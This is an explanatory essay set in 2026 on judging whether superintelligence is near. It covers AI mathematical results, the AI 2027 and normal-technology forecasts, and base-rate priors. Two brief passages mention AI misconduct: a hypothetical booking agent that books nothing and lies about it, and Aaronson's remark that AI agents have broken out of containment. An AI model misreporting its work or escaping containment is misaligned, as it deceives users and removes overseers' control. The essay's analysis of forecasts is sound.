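# How to judge whether superintelligence is near when current AI products look ordinary

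## What the question is and why current products do not answer it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. No such system exists. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have predicted one in the coming years, and some researchers with no AI company to promote expect the same. Others who follow the field just as closely expect AI to be a useful technology that takes decades to spread. The idea of superintelligence goes back to 1965, when the statistician Irving John Good argued that a machine able to improve its own design would produce a better machine, which would improve it further. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard retells Good's argument and asks how anyone can think superintelligence is close when it would have to be much better than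 Microsoft Copilot at making spreadsheets.

The puzzle is more striking now than when Béchard wrote, around the start of 2026. Most people use AI to draft, search, summarise and write code. In the last week of November 2026, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, described sitting through a talk in which every slide was full of text that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had obviously written. The Friday before that week, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On the Monday, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture of theoretical computer science since the late 1970s, and OpenAI published another later that day.

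### What AI proved in 2026

These results are the clearest public evidence of what the best AI can do, partly because a computer can check them. They came quickly. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) reports that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI had written out the whole Navier-Stokes result in Lean, a programming language for spelling out mathematical arguments so completely that a program can verify every step. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results at once.

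The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude", as quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). He published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Within a day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of volunteers had compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Several separate proof checkers had also accepted the argument, and two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. *Verification files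 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) counted 175,187 modules, all of which compiled. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product that programmers use for everyday work.

VP ≠ VNP can be explained with two sums computed from an n × n grid of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, each with one number from every row and column, and half of the products carry a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with every sign plus. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows like a fixed power of n, say n^c. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω allows for a constant factor. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, because n^c equals exp(c log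 n) and (log n)^(4/3) outgrows c log n whatever c is. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2^n operations, which is still far above the proven minimum.

De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, and that these AI proofs do not. They have a point, because the proofs can be hard to read. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, reports her first reaction in *Shtetl-Optimized*, which was that the paper was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. But the objection is about the purpose of mathematics. To judge what AI can do, we need to know whether the proofs are correct,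 and they are. A better reason for caution is that mathematics is one field, with an unusually strict way of checking answers, and superintelligence would have to cover nearly every field.

### Models, products and uses

The same technology can produce both the slides and the theorems because a model, a product and a use are different things. A model is the trained system, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A product puts a model behind an interface and sets which tools it may run, how long it may work and what that costs. ChatGPT and code editors with built-in AI are products. A use is what people ask the product to do, and most requests don't involve proving theorems.

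Models available to the public can do exceptional work. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. It runs in linear time without random choices, and finding such an algorithm had been a huge open problem for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, a public OpenAI model. Zhou reports that a friend asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and had a world record after a couple of days. Claude also wrote the dull slides, from which an observer would have learned something about the speaker but very little about Claude.

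*Capability* is what a model can do under favourable conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into regular use, including the reorganisation of work around it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Arvind Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, divides the process that leads from capability to diffusion into stages, and progress at one stage can have almost no effect on the next. Large language models are an advance in methods, an AI code editor is a product, and people who build simple apps with it are early adopters. Adaptation happens when habits and organisations change, and Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation of software.

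A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models, measures capability. Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. A disappointing product also does not show whether its model is weak, because a strong model may be held back by a poor interface, a tight spending limit or a user who wanted only a summary.

### Why the claim is hard to test

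By contrast, products could directly test the claim that AI can translate contracts. A law firm could take 200 contracts, run half through a product and send half to professional translators, then have bilingual lawyers count the errors without knowing which translations came from the product. It would have an answer in a few weeks. The test would measure the ability the claim is about, so a bad result would count heavily against the claim.

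There is no such test for the claim that superintelligence is near, most obviously because it concerns something that has not happened. Its proponents also don't expect products to look extraordinary long beforehand. Three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, write in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI systems automate AI research. Before that point, they and their critics expect many of the same products, so an ordinary chatbot is little evidence against either view.

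There has already been a small example of this in mathematics. On 12 August 2026 Joseph Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, reported that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. The report was accurate, but the proof arrived 100 days later. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One abrupt success does not guarantee another in a different field, but it does make the current version's failure at a task weak evidence that next year's version will fail too.

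Outsiders also can't see some of the evidence, because AI companies hold results, and probably models, that they have not released. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) reports specific knowledge of a forthcoming breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking, one that endangers no system now in use. He has also heard rumours of more dangerous breakthroughs. He can't confirm them, but takes them seriously because so many earlier rumours about mathematics at the companies turned out to be right. For judging whether superintelligence is near, the most useful private number would be how much AI is speeding up AI research. Even professional forecasters have little data on this. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* co-author calls their figure an educated guess, since nobody on the outside can observe the speedup directly.

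In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt that full access to the AI companies would settle the matter. They argue that the main disputes about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements over how technological change works, and only secondarily disagreements about the technology. This seems right for some of the dispute and wrong for the rest. Whether an AI system can run a research programme unaided is a matter of fact, and access to the companies would help a great deal in establishing it. But two people could read the same company files and still disagree about how fast a society reorganises itself around a new machine, because they rely on different precedents.

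### Three claims that travel together

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates these matters by dividing the claim in three.

His account begins with *imminent recursive self-improvement*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In Williams's version, AI will automate most of that work within a few years and dramatically speed up progress. Self-improvement is a matter of degree. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote, in remarks reprinted by Scientific American, that the field had reached AI that improves "bits of the next AI", but not self-improving AI.

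*Imminent superintelligence* is the claim that this process will quickly yield systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. A milestone on the way is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans across virtually all tasks. The word "strong" is needed because many writers set a lower bar for AGI. For instance, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses "AGI" for a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains. A company could announce AGI in that sense while strong AGI was still some way off.

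*Imminent transformation* is the claim that the world will change radically very soon after superintelligence arrives. Electricity and the internet, by contrast, took decades to alter how people live. Williams describes the change that proponents have in mind as a century of technological progress within ten years.

AI could take over AI research without producing superintelligence, if improvements get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises several versions of this argument, including Ramez Naam's, that diminishing returns make each gain in capability speed up research by less. Recursive self-improvement can level off or keep compounding, as an invented example shows. Suppose automated researchers make their successors 40% better, and each later round brings half the percentage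 gain of the one before: 20%, 10%, 5%. The systems keep improving but never get much beyond twice their starting level. If every round brought the full 40%, ten rounds would multiply the starting level by 29. For the opposing view, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models have recently gone from poor to superhuman, because in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times.

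Superintelligence could also arrive and leave daily life much as it was for years. A system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still need patients and time. New factories would still need sites, steel and permits. The owner might keep the system to itself, or a government might forbid most uses. Proponents answer that a superintelligence would be very good at finding ways around such delays. Perhaps it would, but that is an empirical claim that does not follow from the definition of superintelligence.

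The later claims could also be true even if the earlier ones are false, so evidence against one does not rule out the rest. Human researchers might reach superintelligence without automating their own jobs first, and AI well short of superintelligence might transform an economy through wide use. But the probability that all three claims are true has to be found by multiplying. Someone who gives the first claim 70%, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 70% if both are true should give all three together about 34%.

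Williams leans towards the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is decisive. He thinks the best ones cast doubt on how fast and how far AI will advance, but not on the direction. News that AI has become better at some part of research therefore settles less than either camp tends to suppose, because nearly everyone with a serious view expected it. The pace of improvement would be better evidence of which camp is right.

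To judge that pace, an observer can first write down what each view predicts, then choose a starting probability and ask how far ordinary products should move it. The observer can then examine figures on adoption, revenue and productivity, the gap between benchmark scores and real work, and any evidence that has come out of the AI companies. Forecasters' records, expert disagreement and market prices provide an outside check. Finally, the observer can look for tests and bets where the views predict different outcomes, combine the evidence, and decide how to act while the question is still open.

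## State what each view predicts

Three views about the next few years have serious defenders, and an observer can lay out each as a chain of causes. The views differ on whether AI can take over AI research without constant feedback from the real world, and on whether very capable AI would still spread slowly.

### The near-superintelligence view

This view links Williams's three claims in sequence, with automated AI research leading to superintelligence and then to rapid transformation. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They wanted to make claims concrete enough for others to check years later. They chose 2027 because it seemed the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

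In the part of the story that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI assistants speed up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026. By March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than any human, and it runs 200,000 copies. By June it makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. The public sees little of this, so anyone judging by the products on sale would feel reassured until the summer. In late 2026, people argue about whether AI is a bigger deal than social media or smartphones, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. From January 2027 OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. It doesn't release a cheap AI worker that is better than its typical employee until July, a month after most of its human staff have stopped being useful.

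*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) dates the milestones by estimating how long humans alone would need to get from each one to the next, and how much AI would speed up the work. A speed-up of 5 means that one week with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as five weeks without it. The dates assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no extra computing power for training.

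| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best human AI researcher's whole job | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
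| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The human-only estimates add up to 118 years of work, which the AI systems complete in 13 months. The speed-ups are judgement calls. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first at only 5 times, even though they expect coding to become about 100 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The later figures have less support, and the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

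The view has support inside the AI companies. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, has written that an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded, saying that such self-improvement is not here yet and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready. Outside the companies, Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

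### The normal-technology view

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the world when people deploy it, so the pace depends on how fast products, habits, organisations and laws can change. Most of the limits on that pace lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though better computers are available and the cost of not modernising is enormous.

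Narayanan and Kapoor still think AI is important. They compare it to electricity and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work. In their view, people would still have plenty to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. They also report that many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already thought this way, until the hype made them second-guess themselves.

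### The gradualist view

Gradualists expect AI to keep improving fast and become very powerful, but without an explosion in capability or a sudden transformation. The argument that AI research has diminishing returns supports this view. If this view is right, strong AGI would arrive after many years of steady gains, and institutions would have had time to adjust.

Few people have set this view out as fully as the other two. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, comes close with its "Not-So-Fast Thesis", about the practical problems that might slow a takeoff regardless of how AI improves. FutureSearch predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. But *Takeoff Forecast* reports that four FutureSearch forecasters expected the next step, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher,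 to take 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 years for Kokotajlo and Lifland. That sounds like a later explosion, and a true gradualist would also have to doubt that this step would be so quick.

The line between the gradualist and normal-technology views is also blurred. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan describes chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Systems like that would be AGI or close to it, and "normal" is an odd word for them. The remaining difference is that gradualists expect delays in research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them mainly in deployment.

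### Where the chains part

Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI would take a feedback loop with the real world, not just scaled-up language models, and that this loop would limit the pace. They contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself games such as chess in a few hours, with self-driving cars. The cars took over two decades, because each improvement had to wait for data from real roads and safety limited how fast a company could expand.

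The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If people need so little practice, the two decades show only how inefficiently past AI learned from data, and future AI could do better. This is a good answer about learning but a weaker one about safety, because a company that wants to show its cars rarely kill anyone has to drive them a very long way, however quickly they learned.

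Unlike driving, AI research happens mostly inside computers, where experiments can fail repeatedly without hurting anyone. The comparison with cars therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI can automate AI research, but more reason to doubt that the resulting system would be good at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and that the field sidelined neural networks for decades, so automation might produce many papers but few new ideas. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, accepts that this could happen.

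The dispute about diffusion is partly over which adopters matter. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project objects that these are the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model the day they finish it. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would delay the transformation that is supposed to follow recursive self-improvement, but not recursive self-improvement itself. Evidence about how fast AI spreads through the economy is therefore mainly relevant to predictions about that transformation.

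### What the two camps expected together

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop whose participants included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of agreements, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland helped revise it, and Asterisk published it in November 2025.

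The six agreed on eleven points. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, that strong AGI built and deployed within a decade would not be normal, and that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Six points concern policy: nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend; AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons; developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits; governments need their own expertise; the spread of AI through the economy is generally good; and a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. The other two points are forecasts, which can be checked against some evidence available by December 2026.

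One forecast was that AI would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028. These included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and even the third version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The forecast is coming true early. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, verified that GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the third version in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam when using tools.

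The two camps had already disagreed about what such scores would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. A model could beat every expert on a test of software repairs and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team thinks the gap between test scores and ability on the job is real but smaller. Both camps expected these scores, so the results give little support to either view.

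The second forecast began with the claim that by the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure, but wouldn't book London by accident, or book nothing and then lie about it. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a February 2026 paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability was lagging. That fits the forecast, but the forecast is hard to disprove. The six said only that such failures would not surprise them much, so an agent that booked every flight perfectly in 2027 would not prove them wrong.

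They made riskier predictions for early 2029, saying that the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, strong AGI would probably not exist, and AI would be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own.

The mathematics of 2026 counts against the part of the forecast about science. A defender could quibble with the word "science". In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász places pure mathematics on the border between science and art, partly because it is not experimental. A defender could also question "independently", since a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But a doctoral student whose supervisor picks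 the problem and suggests a first approach still makes the discovery. And the main ideas of the new spanning-tree algorithm came from GPT-6.2 Astra. Most readers in November 2025 would have taken the forecast to rule out such a contribution, which came more than two years before the forecast's date.

A narrower forecast about experimental science may still hold. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) mentions a theory of quantum gravity that a Stanford physicist proposed after months of work with GPT-6 Astra, but no proof checker can confirm that nature follows such a theory. The results in mathematics count against both camps, since both signed the broader forecast. They count slightly more against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI could "blow past human performance", as it does in chess, because research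 mathematics now looks like one of those tasks.

The *AI 2027* team no longer accepts all of this common ground. In November 2025 the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate of how much faster Anthropic is now making progress, produced by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This forecast is hard to reconcile with expecting early 2029 to look like 2025.

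### Why one observation rarely refutes a view

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to beliefs in general. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with background assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but logic alone can't determine which. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, they searched for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. It did not exist, and this time the error was in Newton's theory.

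Suppose an AI company automates nearly all of its coding in 2027 and its models improve no faster than before. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near can blame a shortage of chips. If the models instead improve ten times faster and the economy barely changes, someone who thinks AI is a normal technology will see what they expected, and their opponent can say that a year is too short. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Fisher and Severini trace much of the dispute to assumptions about technological change, which one product release can't test.

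A failed prediction still counts against a view, even when something could excuse the failure. Imagine 100 equally likely futures in which a company has automated its coding. The near-superintelligence view is right in 50 of them. In 45 of those 50, the company has enough chips and its progress speeds up. In the other five, a chip shortage prevents the speedup. In the 50 futures where the view is wrong, progress speeds up in 25. If the observer learns that progress did not speed up, 30 futures remain, and the view is right in only five of them. The view's probability has fallen from one in two to one in six, although nobody has refuted it.

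### Whether either view could turn out false

Critics complain that nothing could count against the normal-technology view, and some of what Narayanan and Kapoor have written supports that complaint. In AI as Normal Technology, they accept that their thesis strikes many readers as almost a tautology. They also write that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to it, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical. The AI Futures Project could not get them to put a date or a probability on transformative AI. They answer that their thesis concerns how AI causes social change, that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's view, and that much depends on what governments and organisations choose to do.

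They have nevertheless made claims that could prove false. In Asterisk, they agree that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs that humans do better than the best AI. In another post, in AI as Normal Technology, they claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting claim is especially useful because a few rounds of elections could test it.

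Critics of the near-superintelligence view complain that the predicted date keeps moving. Such predictions have a long history. Fisher and Severini recount how the historian Henry Adams, reasoning from the growth of coal extraction, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and 2030 seven months later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had.

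But the dates have also moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI was completing longer coding tasks than they had expected. In November, METR's figures implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The team's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%, and they concluded that the model was wrong. Publishing reasons and then revising in both directions is good forecasting practice. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and the AI Futures Project offers bets to people who disagree and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

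Some of the predicted steps are much easier to test than others. *Takeoff Forecast* gives about a 90% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will follow a superhuman coder within a year. If a company had the coder but still lacked the researcher a year later, that would be strong evidence against the view. But the forecast's range for superintelligence extends past 2100, so no delay at that last step could refute it within most readers' lifetimes.

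Scott Aaronson complains about sceptics who never commit to a threshold. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, computer scientists said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment or solved famous mathematical problems. Now that both have happened, some of them say that nobody ever doubted it and name a new threshold. Writing a threshold down beforehand makes it harder to move later. Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds that should make people revise long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research.

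The table applies the same standard to all three views. "Compatible" means that someone who holds the view could accept the observation without giving up any part of the view.

| Observation | Near-superintelligence | Normal-technology | Gradualist | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI breaks benchmark records or proves famous theorems | Expected | Compatible | Expected | No |
| A new model disappoints its users | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | No |
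| Agents still bungle simple errands in 2028 | Compatible before strong AGI | Expected | Compatible | Barely |
| Hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly | Compatible | Expected | Compatible | Barely |
| A company automates its coding and its research speeds up fivefold | Expected | Compatible | Surprising | Near-superintelligence from gradualist |
| AI replaces a company's researchers, then leaps ahead in most fields without wide deployment | Expected | Contradicts it | Contradicts it | Yes, near-superintelligence from both others |
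| AI replaces a company's researchers, then progress levels off | Contradicts it | Compatible | Compatible | Yes, near-superintelligence from both others |
| AI clearly beats the best human teams at forecasting elections | Expected | Contradicts a stated prediction | Compatible | Yes, normal-technology from both others |
| AI that can do most office jobs goes on sale, and five years later people still do most of them | Contradicts it | Expected | Compatible | Yes, near-superintelligence from normal-technology |

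Most AI news belongs in the first four rows, which is why years of it have changed so few minds. The rows about replacing researchers separate the views best, but an outsider would have trouble seeing either event. Outsiders can check the forecasting row without access to an AI company or a five-year wait. But it tests what Narayanan and Kapoor believe about the limits of prediction, and AI could beat every human forecaster even if superintelligence were still far away.

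## Choose a starting probability and weigh the evidence of ordinary products

Most AI news is compatible with all three views, and people who follow it closely still disagree widely, partly because they started with different priors. A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence. Two people can watch the same chatbot make mistakes in a spreadsheet, agree about what the mistakes show, and still disagree about superintelligence because one started at 3% and the other at 50%.

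The usual way to choose a prior is to find a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and count how often the event happened. An insurer who knows only that a driver is 19 starts from the accident rate of 19-year-olds. Superintelligence has no obvious reference class, because nobody has ever built it. An observer has to use looser classes, such as ambitious technologies or inventions that changed society, and the prior depends on which class they pick. They also have to define "near", which in the calculations below means within ten years, by the end of 2036.

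### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked a similar question about repeated failures instead of repeated successes. Researchers founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956, and every year since they have failed to build a machine that matches people at everything. How likely are they to succeed soon?

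Laplace's *rule of succession* assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) across all values of p. After n failures, the chance of failing for another m years is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 70 failures, the chance of failing for another ten years is 71/81, so the chance of success by 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%.

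The calculation is appealing because people can do it without an opinion about how AI works. But the rule makes absurd predictions about the early years. In 1956 it would have given AI a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Forecasters at the time would have known that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. Davidson argues that because the rule starts out too optimistic, it is still too optimistic after counting all the failures.

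The early predictions also depend on the unit of time. Davidson shows that success within the first ten years would have been 99% likely when counting in months and 83% likely when counting in two-year steps. The choice of unit hardly matters now because the long run of failures outweighs it, and counting in months still gives 12%.

A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't depend on what people are trying to build. Neither strong AGI nor superintelligence has appeared in 70 years, so both get 12%. Superintelligence must be at least as hard to build, so 12% can't be right for both unless superintelligence would follow strong AGI almost immediately.

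### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are also an odd way to measure how hard people have tried. The handful of researchers who met at Dartmouth had computers far weaker than a modern phone. A year of their work should not count as much as a year of work in 2026, so research effort or computing power looks like a better unit.

Davidson's "semi-informative priors" allow for this. The user chooses when to start counting, what counts as one attempt, how likely the first attempt was to succeed, and how quickly to lower that probability after failures. In the version Davidson prefers, the user acts as if they had already watched N attempts, one of which succeeded. After n real failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N is 300, with a range from 100 to 1,000.

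Davidson bases the figure of 300 on several reference classes and calls all the arguments fairly weak. The class he finds most relevant is technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he cautiously gives AI a 25% chance in its first 100 years, which corresponds to an N of 300. Inventions that transformed work and society are much rarer. Assuming there have been two, and allowing for faster progress in modern times, he gets a maximum annual probability of 1 in 130.

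Famous mathematical conjectures provide the best data for a base rate, with about 1 in 170 resolved each year, although Davidson thinks they have the least in common with AGI. That rate also comes from a time when only humans were working on them. This year OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day, so those conditions no longer hold and the rate is no guide to the next ten years.

In 2021, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost.

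| What counts as an attempt | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 4% | 1–9% |
| A 1% increase in all the research work done so far | 8% | 2–15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing power used to train one system | 15% | 2–22% |
| Weighted average, with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible | 8% | 1–18% |

Counting attempts by computing power gives the highest figure, mainly because computing power grows so fast that many attempts fit into a few years. Davidson also gave more weight to starting the count late, which leaves out many of the failures. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Faster spending makes success by a given date more likely, but it also means more attempts have already failed.

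The calendar version, updated to count 70 years without success, gives a 10/379 chance of success in the next ten years if N is 300, or a little under 3%. Laplace's rule gives 12%.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, commented that the method is useless because nothing in the history of AI was a clear "first trial". The model is indeed an unrealistic description of research. Davidson defends it by arguing that the result depends mostly on the inputs, and that a more realistic model with several necessary steps gives similar figures after a few decades. This is fair, but it means the output is only as reliable as the rough judgements about history used as inputs.

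The method also deliberately ignores nearly everything people know about AI. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had succeeded. That person has never seen ChatGPT, so everything from dull chatbots to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis still has to be added as evidence. An observer who has already raised the prior because AI is improving so fast should not count the same improvement again.

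### Whether the claim is extraordinary

Williams gives a general reason to start with a low probability, since crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. What Williams calls the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history in the next few years. Most predictions of that kind have been wrong.

The maxim is sound, but it doesn't supply a probability. If an observer puts superintelligence in the rarest of Davidson's classes, alongside the two inventions that transformed society, its probability is at most 1 in 130 per year, or about 7% per decade. That is lower than 12% but far above the one in a million that might suit a claim about ghosts. Unlike ghosts, superintelligence would not conflict with well-tested physics. To go far below 7%, an observer needs a specific reason to think that superintelligence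 is harder to build than those inventions were, or that this decade is no more promising than the average one. The second would be hard to argue when several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, also accepts the maxim but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems.

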